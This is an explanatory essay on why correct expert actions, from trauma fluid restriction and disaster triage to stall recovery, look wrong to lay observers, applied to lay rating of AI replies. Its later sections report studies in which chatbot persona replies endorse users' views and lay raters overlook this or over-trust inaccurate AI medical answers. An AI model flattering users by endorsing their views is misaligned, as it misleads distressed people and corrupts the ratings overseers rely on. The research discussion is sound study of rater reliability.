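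The review's total of 1,158 patients seems to count most of the 90 people in the Houston interim report twice. The trials above had 598, 110, 192 and 168 patients, which makes 1,068, and adding those 90 gives exactly 1,158. This makes little difference to the result, since pooling the death counts of the four separate trials, using 24-hour deaths for the ambulance pilot, gives an odds ratio of about 0.68.

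More importantly, the result depends heavily on the 1994 Bickell trial. Without it, the same calculation gives about 0.63, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.36 to 1.09. The later trials also suggest a benefit, but their combined result is consistent with no benefit.

A second meta-analysis from the same year deserves less weight, although its result looks much stronger. Owattanapanich, Chittawatanarat and colleagues (2018), in *Risks and benefits of hypotensive resuscitation in patients with traumatic hemorrhagic shock*, pooled 24 studies and found that permissive hypotension halved the risk of death. But 15 of the 20 randomised trials did not describe their method of randomisation, and small studies with unimpressive results seemed to be missing, probably because they were never published. A statistical correction for the missing studies shrank the reduction from 50% to 35%. The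 meta-analysis also counted the Houston interim and final reports as separate trials.

No trial of permissive hypotension is nearly as large as the main trial of tranexamic acid, a cheap drug that stops clots from breaking down. That trial, which Kenyon and Leighton describe, had 20,211 patients, and deaths fell from 16.0% to 14.5%. *Is it time to reframe resuscitation in trauma?* (*Emergency Medicine Journal*, 2025) makes the same comparison and calls doctors' blood pressure targets arbitrary.

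The large trials published in 2026 don't settle what blood pressure to aim for, because they tested what to put in the drip. AABB's *SWiFT Trial Finds No Advantage to Prehospital Whole Blood* (2026) reports that giving whole blood before hospital did not improve survival over giving red cells and plasma separately. The TOWAR trial, published in May, also tested whole blood. Critical Care Reviews' *TOWAR trial* describes a wider shift in trauma care away from salt water and towards early blood products. This shift makes the older trials harder to apply, because they partly measured the harm done by litres of salt water, which fewer patients now get.

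A July 2026 study of chest injuries, *DCR-like restrictive resuscitation is associated with enhanced oxygen metabolism*, compares blood pressure targets, and its title reports better clotting and less inflammation with the restrictive approach. But the study grouped patients by the goals their doctors had written down, and doctors may well have chosen the restrictive approach for patients who were already doing better.

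There is fairly good evidence against giving patients litres of crystalloid before surgery. The evidence for any particular low blood pressure is weaker, because the trials mostly failed to achieve their low target pressures.

### What the guideline recommends, and when it recommends the opposite

*The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* (Rossaint, Afshari and colleagues, 2023), now in its sixth edition, recommends restricted fluid and a systolic pressure of 80 to 90 until major bleeding has stopped. It grades the recommendation as strong and the evidence as moderate-quality, but cautions that the trials are small and that larger ones should confirm it. The low targets in Tran's five trials were systolic pressures of 50 to 70, or a mean pressure of 50, so 80 to 90 is something of a compromise between those targets and what doctors used to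 do.

The recommendation changes with the patient:

| Patient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Still bleeding, no sign of brain injury | Systolic pressure of 80–90 (mean of 50–60) |
| Still below 80 systolic despite fluid | Add noradrenaline, a drug that tightens blood vessels |
| Severe brain injury | Mean pressure of at least 80 |
| Spinal injury | Do not use permissive hypotension |
| Elderly, or long-term high blood pressure | Consider carefully, as it may be unsafe |

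The number 80 appears twice with different meanings. A *systolic* pressure of 80 is low, but a *mean* pressure of 80 corresponds to a reading of about 110 over 65, which is close to normal.

Brain injury reverses the advice to keep blood pressure low because the skull can't expand, so pressure inside it rises when an injured brain swells. The pressure driving blood through the brain is roughly the mean arterial pressure minus the pressure in the skull. If the skull pressure has risen to 20 mmHg, a mean arterial pressure of 80 leaves 60 to drive blood through the brain. A mean of 55 leaves only 35, which could starve brain tissue that might otherwise have recovered. The evidence for keeping pressure higher after brain injury is also weak, and the guideline grades it lower than the evidence for permissive hypotension.

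Suppose a trainee paramedic asks an AI how to treat the man with the stab wound, and a rater compares two replies. One advises giving two litres of fluid to bring his blood pressure back to normal. The other advises withholding fluid while he is talking and has a pulse at the wrist, and getting him to a surgeon. A lay rater could easily prefer the first, although this is a guess, since none of these trials measured lay opinion. Teaching the rater that low pressure is good would fix this case but create a new problem, because the second reply could be the dangerous one if the man had also hit his head hard and become unresponsive.

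### Sorting casualties after a disaster

**Triage** means sorting patients by priority. On an ordinary day, an emergency department sees the sickest first, and someone with a sprained ankle waits. That works because the staff will get to everyone eventually. After a bombing or a train crash they may not, and a patient can die while the staff are treating someone else.

Systems differ in their details and colours, but most use categories like these:

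- **Immediate:** likely to die soon without treatment, and likely to survive with it.
- **Delayed:** seriously hurt, but able to wait a few hours.
- **Minor:** can usually walk, and can wait longer.
- **Expectant:** still alive, but unlikely to survive even with the care available.

In START, a triage method common in the United States, rescuers first ask everyone who can walk to move to one side. They then spend less than a minute on each remaining person. If someone isn't breathing, the rescuer opens the person's airway. If the person still doesn't breathe, the rescuer gives them a separate tag for those who are dead or beyond help and moves on. Anyone who is breathing very fast, has poor circulation, or can't follow a simple instruction goes in the immediate group.

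When thirty people are bleeding nearby, a rescuer may walk away from someone who has just stopped breathing without trying chest compressions. Compressions would tie up the rescuer for a patient who will almost certainly die anyway. This looks wrong to a bystander because on any other day it would be a terrible mistake. Patients labelled "expectant", meaning they are not expected to survive with the care available, should still get pain relief and company if anyone is free to give it. The label can change, so a patient whom nobody could treat at noon may go to surgery at two if more teams arrive.

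### When treating the sickest first saves fewer people

Here is an example with invented numbers. A small hospital has one operating theatre and six hours before help arrives. It has eight casualties:

- Two are gravely injured. Each needs three hours of surgery, which gives a 20% chance of survival. Without it they will die.
- Six are seriously injured. Each needs one hour of surgery, which gives a 90% chance of survival. Without it, each has a 30% chance.

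There is time for the two gravely injured patients or for the other six.

| Who gets surgery | Expected survivors among the two | Expected survivors among the six | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two gravely injured | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| The six seriously injured | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Treating the sickest first would lead to about three more deaths. Each hour of surgery adds about 0.07 expected survivors when spent on a gravely injured patient, compared with 0.6 when spent on a less badly injured one. Even if surgery gave the gravely injured a 60% chance of survival, operating on them first would save only 3.0 people.

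But the answer depends on how likely the six are to survive the wait. Suppose each of them had an 85% chance of surviving those six hours without surgery. On average, 5.5 people would then survive if doctors operated on the two gravely injured patients, and 5.4 if they operated on the six, so treating the sickest first would again be right. A rater who sees only that a doctor passed over a dying patient can't tell whether the choice was right without knowing how many others were waiting, how long each operation takes, and what delay would do to each patient.

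### Why caution can cost lives

**Over-triage** means putting people in a more urgent category than they need. Under-triage is the reverse, and people naturally fear it because it leaves a badly injured person waiting. In everyday trauma care, specialists deliberately accept a lot of over-triage to avoid under-triage, since sending a few people to a trauma centre unnecessarily costs money but rarely causes deaths. The American College of Surgeons has long considered an over-triage rate of 25% to 35% acceptable if it keeps under-triage below about 5%.

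In a disaster, patients who are given priority unnecessarily compete with the critically injured for the same surgeons, scanners and beds. After the London bombings of July 2005, rescuers gave 55 people priority, but only 20 of them turned out to be critically injured, so about 64% of the group was over-triaged. If hospitals could have treated only 20 people at first and had picked them at random from the 55, they would have reached only about seven of the critically injured.

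The best-known evidence that this happens comes from a 2002 review of ten terrorist bombings, in which the surgeon Eric Frykberg found that the death rate among critically injured survivors rose closely in line with the over-triage rate. But ten events is a small sample, and a chaotic disaster could raise both rates without one causing the other.

London is a partial counterexample. Despite the high over-triage rate, only 3 of the 20 critically injured patients died in hospital, and Christopher Aylwin and colleagues, who analysed the response, concluded that a shortage of resources was not to blame. Over-triage was lower at the scenes where experienced medical teams sorted the casualties. London had many large hospitals within reach, so over-triage probably kills mainly when hospitals run out of capacity. Nobody can run a randomised trial of bombings, so the case for triage rests more on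 arithmetic and experience than the case for restricting fluid does.

### What the public thinks of triage

The COVID-19 pandemic made the question urgent for the wider public, because hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In 2020 Dominic Wilkinson and colleagues gave 763 UK adults a series of scenarios in which two patients needed the last ventilator, and asked them to choose one patient or toss a coin. Depending on how much the patients' chances of survival differed, 72% to 93% chose the patient with the better chance. Participants tossed a coin more often when the chances were close. Most were also willing to take a ventilator away from a patient who was doing badly and give it to a new patient with better prospects.

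So the public seems to accept much of the reasoning behind triage, but the survey gave people each patient's chances. Someone watching a rescuer walk past a dying person doesn't have those figures and would probably assume that stopping to help would work. Better information could correct this factual misunderstanding.

Other people know the facts and still object. In a 1996 experiment, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people how to spend a fixed screening budget. A cheap test for everyone would prevent 1,000 deaths, while a better test for half the people would prevent 1,100. Among 568 prospective jurors, 56% chose the cheap test, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision-making. The question stated how many deaths each option would prevent, so they knew their choice meant 100 more deaths. They valued an equal chance for everyone above saving more lives.

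People may also judge a decision differently from how they judge the person who makes it. In 2021 Jim Everett and colleagues published an experiment on trust in leaders who took different sides in pandemic dilemmas. The nearly 24,000 participants, from 22 countries, had less trust in leaders who endorsed harming some people to save more. Raters likewise judge an AI system's reply as well as the policy in it, so a rater might agree that the policy saves more lives and still mark down a chatbot that recommends it coldly.

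Some moral objections have changed what experts do. In 2010 Alabama adopted emergency criteria that appeared to let hospitals deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. After disability advocates complained in 2020, the state agreed with the federal health department's civil rights office to withdraw the criteria. The advocates understood how ventilators work, but they thought the plan treated some lives as worth less than others. A rater would have had good reason to mark down an AI system for repeating those criteria.

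Age raises a similar problem. In Wilkinson's survey, 71% to 79% of people gave the ventilator to the younger patient. If both patients are equally likely to survive, that choice saves more years of life but not more lives, and medical training doesn't settle which goal to pursue.

Triage therefore only partly fits the definition of an expert-correct action. As with the door-handle question, a single rating would mix a question of fact (whether operating on the six patients leaves more people alive) with one of value (whether doctors should aim for the most survivors). Developers could split the rating, as Coyne recommends, by asking raters first which plan would leave more people alive and then which plan the doctors should follow. A rater who gets the first question wrong needs more information. If a rater gets it right and still prefers to treat the dying patient, they disagree with the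 plan on moral grounds, and replacing them with a trauma surgeon would only hide that disagreement.

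## Where else do correct actions look wrong, and why?

Teaching is easier to study than triage, because researchers can ask students how much they think they learned and then give them a test.

### Classes that feel worse and teach more

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics to 149 Harvard students. In the lecture version, an experienced instructor worked smoothly through each example problem while students filled in the answers. In the active version, students first tried the problem in small groups and then saw the same solution. The slides and handouts were identical, and every student had one class of each kind.

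After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question test. Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than students in the lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures are normally distributed, the average student in an active class outscored about 68% of lecture students, but about 71% of lecture students rated their learning higher than that average student did.

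The researchers interviewed 17 of the students, and 15 said the active classes were disjointed. Many also described frustration and confusion. They seem to have judged the class partly by how smooth the explanation was, which is a reasonable guide to a lecturer's skill but a poor guide to how much they learned. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately.

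Not everyone makes this mistake. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports that medical students in a similar experiment felt they learned *more* in the active sessions. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, most students felt they had learned a great deal, though the share was lower in classes with a lot of group work (67.5%) than in classes with little (77%).

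A weakness of the Harvard test is that students took it within minutes of the class. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) followed students into later courses. The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and requires them all to take later courses that build on it. Carrell and West could therefore compare introductory calculus professors by their student ratings, their students' results in calculus, and the same students' results in later mathematics, science and engineering courses.

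Professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (a correlation of 0.36) but worse in later courses (a correlation of −0.31). The professor who ranked last on students' results in later courses ranked sixth on ratings and seventh on calculus results. Students of less experienced professors did better on the calculus exam, while students of more experienced professors did better in later courses.

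Carrell and West can only guess at the reason. Every professor saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it. The effects are also small: a professor one standard deviation better raised a student's results by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Still, the exam was misleading in the same direction as the ratings, although it looks much more objective. Someone who rates AI tutors at the end of a session, or even after a quiz, could prefer the one that teaches less.

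### Sending a patient home without antibiotics

Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Kenealy and Arroll (2025), in *Antibiotics for the common cold and acute purulent rhinitis*, found no evidence that antibiotics help with a cold, and good evidence that they cause side effects in adults. A doctor who offers only advice is therefore right, but can seem unhelpful to a patient who came for treatment.

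*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) looked at 47,695 video visits for colds and bronchitis that patients had rated out of five stars.

| What the patient got | Visits rated five stars | Visits rated one star |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another drug, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray | 95.6% | 0.4% |
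| No prescription | 92.4% | 2.4% |

Kambam and colleagues doubt that the difference in five-star ratings is meaningful, and for most purposes they are probably right. But one-star ratings were about 17 times as common without a prescription as with an antibiotic, so a doctor who mainly wants to avoid angry patients has a reason to prescribe. The middle row also suggests that patients partly reward getting *something*. However, patients were not randomly assigned, and those who got antibiotics may have differed in other ways.

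The doctors in this practice had been trained to explain why antibiotics weren't needed. Prescribing an antibiotic still multiplied their odds of a five-star rating by about 2.6, after adjustment. It more than tripled the odds in an earlier telemedicine study, described in CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study suggests antibiotic stewardship, high provider ratings can coexist*. The training might explain the difference, but the two studies also covered different illnesses and years.

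The review *Delayed antibiotics for respiratory infections* found that 92% of patients were satisfied with immediate antibiotics, 87% with a delayed prescription and 83% with no antibiotics, although most clinical outcomes were the same.

Other research finds that the problem comes mostly from patients' expectations. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with coughs in several countries, only those who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied without them. Staub, Pellegrino and colleagues (2021), in *Veteran Satisfaction for Upper Respiratory-Tract Infection (URI) Visits*, found that US veterans' satisfaction was related to whether they had expected antibiotics but not to whether they got them. So a lay rater who knows that colds are viral may recognize that withholding antibiotics is correct.

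### Feeding peanut to babies at risk of allergy

Giving peanut butter to a baby with severe eczema and an egg allergy sounds reckless, and experts used to think it was. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* quotes official British and American advice from 1998 that babies with a family history of allergic disease should avoid peanuts until they were three. The advice stood until 2009. According to *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*, the 2010 US guidelines offered no strategy for preventing peanut allergy because nobody had done definitive studies.

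*Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* describes a comparison of Jewish children in Britain and Israel. The two groups had similar ancestry, but peanut allergy was ten times as common in one as in the other, and the two countries fed babies very differently. This comparison led to the Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial, which reported in 2015. Researchers randomly assigned 640 high-risk babies aged 4 to 11 months either to avoid peanut until they were five or to eat it regularly, in amounts equal to about three teaspoons of peanut butter a week. At age five, 17.2% of the avoiders were allergic, compared with 3.2% of those who ate peanut, according to *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*.

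Of 100 such babies whose parents follow the new advice, about 3 become allergic anyway, 14 avoid an allergy they would otherwise have had, and 83 would not have become allergic either way. The parents of the 3 will remember who told them to feed their child peanut butter, but the parents of the 14 can't know that it helped, because their children look exactly like the other 83.

Some babies in the trial already had a small skin reaction to peanut, which would make most parents more reluctant to feed it to them, but these babies gained the most from eating it. *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports that 35.3% of them became allergic if they avoided peanut and 10.6% if they ate it. The researchers had excluded another 76 babies with larger reactions, because those babies were probably allergic already and feeding them peanut could have been dangerous.

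### Pointing a falling aircraft at the ground

The angle at which a wing meets the air is called the angle of attack. If it gets too steep, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, and the wing stalls, losing much of the lift that holds the aircraft up. This kind of stall has nothing to do with the engine. The *Airplane Flying Handbook*, published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, stresses that a stall depends directly on the angle of attack and not on airspeed.

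When an aircraft stalls, it sinks, and the natural response is to pull the nose up. That increases the wing's angle to the oncoming air and makes the stall worse. The pilot has to push the nose down, losing height to restore lift. A passenger who could see the controls would probably think the pilot was steering toward a crash.

Professional pilots get this wrong too. In February 2009, the captain of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo pulled back on the controls when the stall warning activated, and 50 people died. Four months later, an Air France jet stalled over the Atlantic and fell for more than three minutes, mostly with a pilot holding the nose up, and 228 people died. France's accident investigators reported that the stall warning cut out when the measured airspeed became too low for the computer to accept as valid. For a few seconds, correctly lowering the nose brought back the speed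 reading and set off the warning, while raising the nose silenced it.

Training had contributed to the problem. AIN (2012), an aviation news service, notes that older procedures had emphasised losing as little altitude as possible, which gives a pilot a reason to keep the nose up. FAA's *Stall and Stick Pusher Training* (2012) made reducing the angle of attack the main response to the first sign of a stall. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Stall-Recovery Change* connects the new approach to the Colgan and Air France accidents. FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015) replaced the 2012 document after reviews of accidents in which pilots had again reacted wrongly, according to Aero Crew News' *Stall Recognition and Extended Envelope Training for Pilots*. Even an experienced pilot, if trained under the old procedures, might therefore have rated the better answer lower.

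### Lighting a fire to escape a fire

On 5 August 1949, a wildfire in Mann Gulch, Montana, cut 16 firefighters off from the river they were walking towards. They turned and hurried uphill through dry grass with the fire behind them. *Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993) reconstructs what happened from survivors' accounts and models of fire behaviour, so its times and speeds are estimates. Near the end, the fire was probably moving at about 660 feet a minute, or 7.5 miles an hour. Nobody could keep up that speed for long on a steep, rocky slope in the heat.

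With the fire about 50 yards away, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped and lit the grass in front of him. He wanted to burn off a patch so the main fire would have no fuel there. He called to the men to join him in the ashes. One of them reportedly said, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" and none of them stayed. Thirteen died. Dodge lay face down while the fire passed over him, and according to his own account, quoted by Wildfire Today, his clothes weren't scorched. Two others survived by scrambling through a gap in the rocks at the top of the slope.

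It's hard to blame the crew. They had seconds to decide, Dodge had no time to explain, and he later said he had never heard of anyone lighting an escape fire. Even the two survivors who passed close to his fire thought he meant it as some kind of barrier. The father of one of the dead men, a retired forest ranger, later argued that Dodge's fire had trapped the others. The escape fire is a borderline case under this reference's definition. It worked and the reasoning was sound, but specialists in Dodge's position would not generally have lit one in 1949.

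Rothermel contrasts this with a 1985 fire in Idaho, in which 73 firefighters lay under reflective shelters for one to two hours while the forest burned around them. They were badly frightened, but none ran. All had practised the procedure except a bulldozer operator, whom another firefighter had to pull from his machine and put into a shelter.

### Why observers get it wrong

One reason correct actions look wrong is that observers see the drawbacks before the benefits. Students rate a calculus professor before taking the later courses that would show how well they were taught. Exposure therapy frightens the patient at first but helps over the following weeks.

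Sometimes the benefit can't be seen because it is something that didn't happen, as with the 14 babies who escape a peanut allergy or the bleeding patient whose clot stays in place. To recognize it, an observer would need to know what would have happened otherwise, and only a trial can show that. This also makes it hard to learn from experience, since a doctor could recommend feeding babies peanut early for an entire career and never be able to identify a patient who benefited.

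Correct actions can also look wrong because people want to see something done. A patient with a cold wants a prescription, and the brother of the man with the stab wound wants to see fluid going into his arm. At Mann Gulch, running must have seemed much more like an escape than lying down.

The observer may also be looking at one person while the expert is thinking about many. Unnecessary antibiotics help breed resistant bacteria, which harm other patients later, and triage makes no sense if you look at only one casualty. In a 1990 experiment, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky described the same medical problem to doctors either as one patient or as a group of similar patients. Of the doctors given the one-patient version, 30% recommended an extra test that was unlikely to find anything, compared with 17% of those given the group version. The doctors had the same training, so the wording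 alone changed what looked right to them.

Finally, the right action often depends on a fact that the observer doesn't have. An outsider can see that an aircraft's nose is high but not the angle at which the air meets its wings. A parent can't see a skin-test result from across the room, and a bystander can't see whether a bleeding man also has a swollen brain. This is probably the easiest cause of misjudgment to fix, because someone can tell the rater the missing fact. A prediction that the patient will feel better in three months is less likely to work, since the rater has to take it on trust.

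In the stall, peanut and escape-fire cases, the remedy also resembles the danger. The pilot points a falling aircraft at the ground, the parent feeds peanut to a child who might become allergic to it, and Dodge starts a fire. Keeping away from whatever hurts you is an excellent rule almost everywhere else, so an observer who applies it here is making a reasonable mistake.

### Action bias and omission bias

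Psychologists call the preference for acting over doing nothing **action bias**. The best-known evidence comes from football. In 2007 Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues analysed 286 penalty kicks and found that goalkeepers dived left or right 94% of the time, although 29% of kicks went to the centre. Keepers who stayed in the middle saved 33% of kicks, compared with 13% to 14% for those who dived. The researchers argue that keepers dive because conceding a goal feels worse after standing still. But keepers stayed in the middle for only about 18 kicks, so the 33% figure represents roughly six saves. If they stayed there more often, kickers would also stop aiming at the middle.

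Doctors may have a similar tendency. In 1934 the American Child Health Association reported on 1,000 New York schoolchildren, of whom 611 had had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended surgery for 174. Different doctors then examined the 215 judged healthy and recommended it for 99. In a third round, doctors recommended it for 51 of the remaining 116. The doctors may simply have expected nearly half of any group to need the operation, but either way they erred towards surgery each time.

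**Omission bias**, roughly the opposite, is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. In a 1990 experiment, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but kill some children. Many participants would accept the vaccine only if its risk was well below 10 in 10,000, although any lower figure would leave the child safer. The finding is disputed. In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb asked similar questions in a different way, and a clear majority chose to vaccinate even when the two risks were equal.

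When a doctor withholds antibiotics, people whose omission bias is stronger should be glad to avoid a drug that could cause side effects, while people whose action bias is stronger should be annoyed. The ratings suggest that action bias is slightly stronger overall. Omission bias is probably stronger when parents decide whether to feed a baby peanut, because a parent who feeds it and sees a bad reaction has caused that reaction, while a parent who avoids peanut and later has an allergic child just seems unlucky.

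Which bias wins may depend on what happened beforehand, since people seem to expect action when things are already going badly. In a 2002 experiment by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues, participants read about two football coaches whose teams had lost, one of whom had changed his players before the match and one of whom hadn't. With no other information, most participants thought the coach who made the change would feel more regret. But if both teams had also lost their previous match, most thought the coach who did nothing would feel more regret.

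That fits the medical cases fairly well. The man with the cold wants treatment because he is already ill, while the baby's parents would rather do nothing because the baby is well. If the same is true of people who rate AI systems, they would be too hard on replies that advise a sick person to wait or a healthy person to take a small risk. But this is a big extrapolation from a story about football coaches, and a designer shouldn't correct ratings based on it.

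### When the same action is a mistake

Each of these actions is correct only under certain conditions and looks much the same when those conditions aren't met, so these examples don't show that an action is more likely to be right because it looks wrong.

| Action | Right when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Letting students struggle before explaining | They know enough to attempt the problem | They lack the basics |
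| Withholding antibiotics | The patient has a cold | The patient has pneumonia |
| Feeding a baby peanut | A skin test shows little or no reaction | The baby is already allergic |
| Lowering the nose | The wing has stalled, or is about to | The aircraft is flying normally |
| Lighting an escape fire | Light grass will burn out in seconds | Heavy timber will burn for an hour |

The first row has evidence on both sides. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than those who had spent the time solving problems. The Harvard students had studied physics for 12 weeks before the experiment, and they always got the full solution afterwards.

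Withholding antibiotics also carries a measurable risk. In *Safety of reduced antibiotic prescribing for self limiting respiratory tract infections*, Gulliford, Moore and colleagues (2016) compared 610 British general practices. They estimated that if a practice with 7,000 patients cut the share of consultations for these infections that end in an antibiotic prescription by 10%, it would see about one more case of pneumonia a year and one more abscess near the tonsils a decade. They found no clear increase in meningitis or other rarer complications. Practices that prescribe less may differ in other ways, so lower prescribing might not explain all of the extra cases. Gulliford and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that 39 prescriptions might prevent one case of pneumonia in people over 65. So a relative may be right to object when a doctor sends an 80-year-old with a chesty cough home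 without antibiotics.

Pilots can also make the opposite mistake and lower the nose when the plane isn't stalling. In February 2019, an Atlas Air cargo jet was approaching Houston in cloud when its first officer became disoriented. Twin & Turbine, an aviation magazine, reports that he pitched the jet 50 degrees nose down and that it exceeded 400 knots. On the cockpit recording, he says they are stalling, but they weren't. All three people on board died. Someone who had learned only that lowering the nose looks wrong but is right would have approved of what he did.

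Even Dodge needed luck. His fire burned straight up the slope towards the ridge, although the strong wind behind it should have driven it up the gulch in the direction his men were running. Perhaps, as Rothermel suggests, the rising smoke and heat of the main fire briefly blocked the wind. If the escape fire had gone up the gulch, it might have killed people itself.

The cases in this section are also a biased sample. They are famous because the strange-looking action turned out to be right, and few people write papers about the many actions that looked wrong and were wrong. To see why this matters, suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 actions, of which 900 are right, and a lay rater objects to 10% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The rater will object to 150 actions, 90 of which are right, so most of the objections are mistaken. But an action the rater objects to has a 40% chance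 of being wrong, compared with about 5% for one the rater accepts, so ignoring the objections would throw away useful information.

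## How far do lay raters and experts disagree about AI answers?

The earlier example, in which a lay rater objects to 10% of correct actions and 60% of wrong ones, uses invented figures. To measure the real rates, researchers would need to have lay people and specialists judge a mix of AI answers that good evidence supports and worse ones, without knowing who wrote each answer. Researchers have done parts of this in medicine, law and writing, but hardly anyone has tested answers that are correct but look wrong.

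The existing studies show three different things, although it is easy to read them all as showing that "lay people get it wrong". Suppose 100 lay raters judge the supportive and reassuring replies to the fifth door-handle question.

- **Raters mark down the correct answer.** They see both replies, and 80 of them pick the reassuring one. This is false rejection.
- **Raters can't tell the answers apart.** They see both replies, and about 50 pick each.
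- **Raters accept a wrong answer.** They see only the reassuring reply, and 80 of them call it good. This is false approval. They might have approved the supportive reply too, so the result doesn't show which one they would choose.

Evidence that lay people can't tell good answers from bad doesn't show that they rate good answers lower. When raters split evenly between two replies, a reward model learns no preference for either. The result is much worse when raters reliably pick a reassuring but wrong reply, because the model learns to prefer it.

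### What lay raters miss in emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay people notice when a chatbot takes the user's side. They collected 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as the poster's close friend, and once as their licensed therapist.

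The researchers looked for three kinds of behaviour in the replies, and one reply can show all three. Suppose a woman writes that her sister skipped her birthday because her sister has never cared about her. A reply can soothe ("that sounds really painful"), reframe ("could something else have kept her away?") or endorse her view ("she clearly doesn't care about you").

Two AI judges scored nearly 9,000 replies. The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default. The therapist version also reframed more and endorsed less, while the friend version did the reverse. Friend-style replies agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than therapist-style ones, and with the user's moral judgement of other people 7 points more often. Chi and colleagues worry that such agreement could strengthen a distressing and possibly mistaken view of events, and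 that people will overlook it because the tone is calm and kind.

To check the AI judges, two clinically trained people from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies. Then 94 US adults recruited online each read one post and its three replies. They filled in a simplified version of the same checklist and rated how helpful and how desirable each reply was. About three people rated each reply, and a behaviour counted as noticed if most of them marked it.

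| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | Lay raters caught it when both experts marked it present | Lay raters marked it absent when both experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 60% | 86% |

(Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce.)

The 60% for endorsing is 18 cases out of 30. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The checklist splits endorsing into three parts and counts each separately, so the 30 cases may come from fewer than 30 replies.

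The table only partly supports Chi and colleagues' description of this as a blind spot for endorsement. The last two columns add up to 145 for soothing, 147 for reframing and 146 for endorsing, so by that measure lay majorities separated present from absent about equally well for all three. They were more willing to say that a reply soothed than that it endorsed. But individual lay raters agreed with one another far less about endorsing than about the other two, scoring 0.08 for endorsing and nearly 0.3 for soothing and reframing on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect.

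Overall helpfulness ratings differed little between styles. On a scale from 0 to 4, friend-style replies averaged 2.87, therapist-style replies 2.78 and default replies 2.73. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any friend–therapist difference under half a point as negligible, and the actual difference was 0.09. Participants did sense some difference in style, since they correctly guessed which persona had written a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

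Lay raters in this study scored the friend-style and therapist-style replies similarly, perhaps because they couldn't tell them apart. The study doesn't show which reply was better, or that lay raters marked the better one down. The two experts marked which behaviours were present, but nobody asked them which reply they would recommend. Endorsing someone's view is sometimes right, for instance when somebody really has treated them badly. If the two kinds of reply were about equally good overall, the lay raters' similar scores were correct.

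The expert ratings are also limited evidence. There were only two experts, and their agreement of 0.40 on endorsing has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so they may have agreed only slightly more than chance. The 30 cases are those on which both experts agreed, which were probably the more obvious ones. The lay raters were reading about a stranger's problem and saw only a first reply to a single message. Most importantly, the study didn't measure what happened to the people who wrote the posts or to anyone else who received such a reply, so we don't know whether endorsement made anybody worse off.

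Raters can also miss something in a plainly correct answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes an experiment with 300 online participants who spoke English, German or Chinese. They read chatbot replies to a student whose request for search terms and study resources contained a false statement. Some replies said outright that the statement was false, and others only hinted at it. Participants rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading.

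English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 29% of the time after a hint and 47% of the time after an outright correction. Results for German speakers were similar. Oddly, Chinese speakers reliably changed their minds only after replies that first affirmed the statement and then hinted at the problem. The replies to such requests averaged about 47 lines, and the correction took up two or three of them. Participants had to pick out search terms and weren't told to check facts, so a paid rater told to judge accuracy would probably do better, though one who missed the correction couldn't reward it.

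### Accepting weak medical answers

The clearest evidence of false approval comes from Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 patient questions and doctors' answers to them from an online health platform, then had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying yes, maybe or no. By their combined scores, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

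Next, 96 lay people each read 10 question-and-answer pairs without knowing the source.

| Source of the answer | Lay raters called it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Lay raters accepted most of the AI answers that physicians had doubts about, and trusted these low-accuracy answers about as much as doctors' answers. The slight difference in favor of the AI answers could be due to chance.

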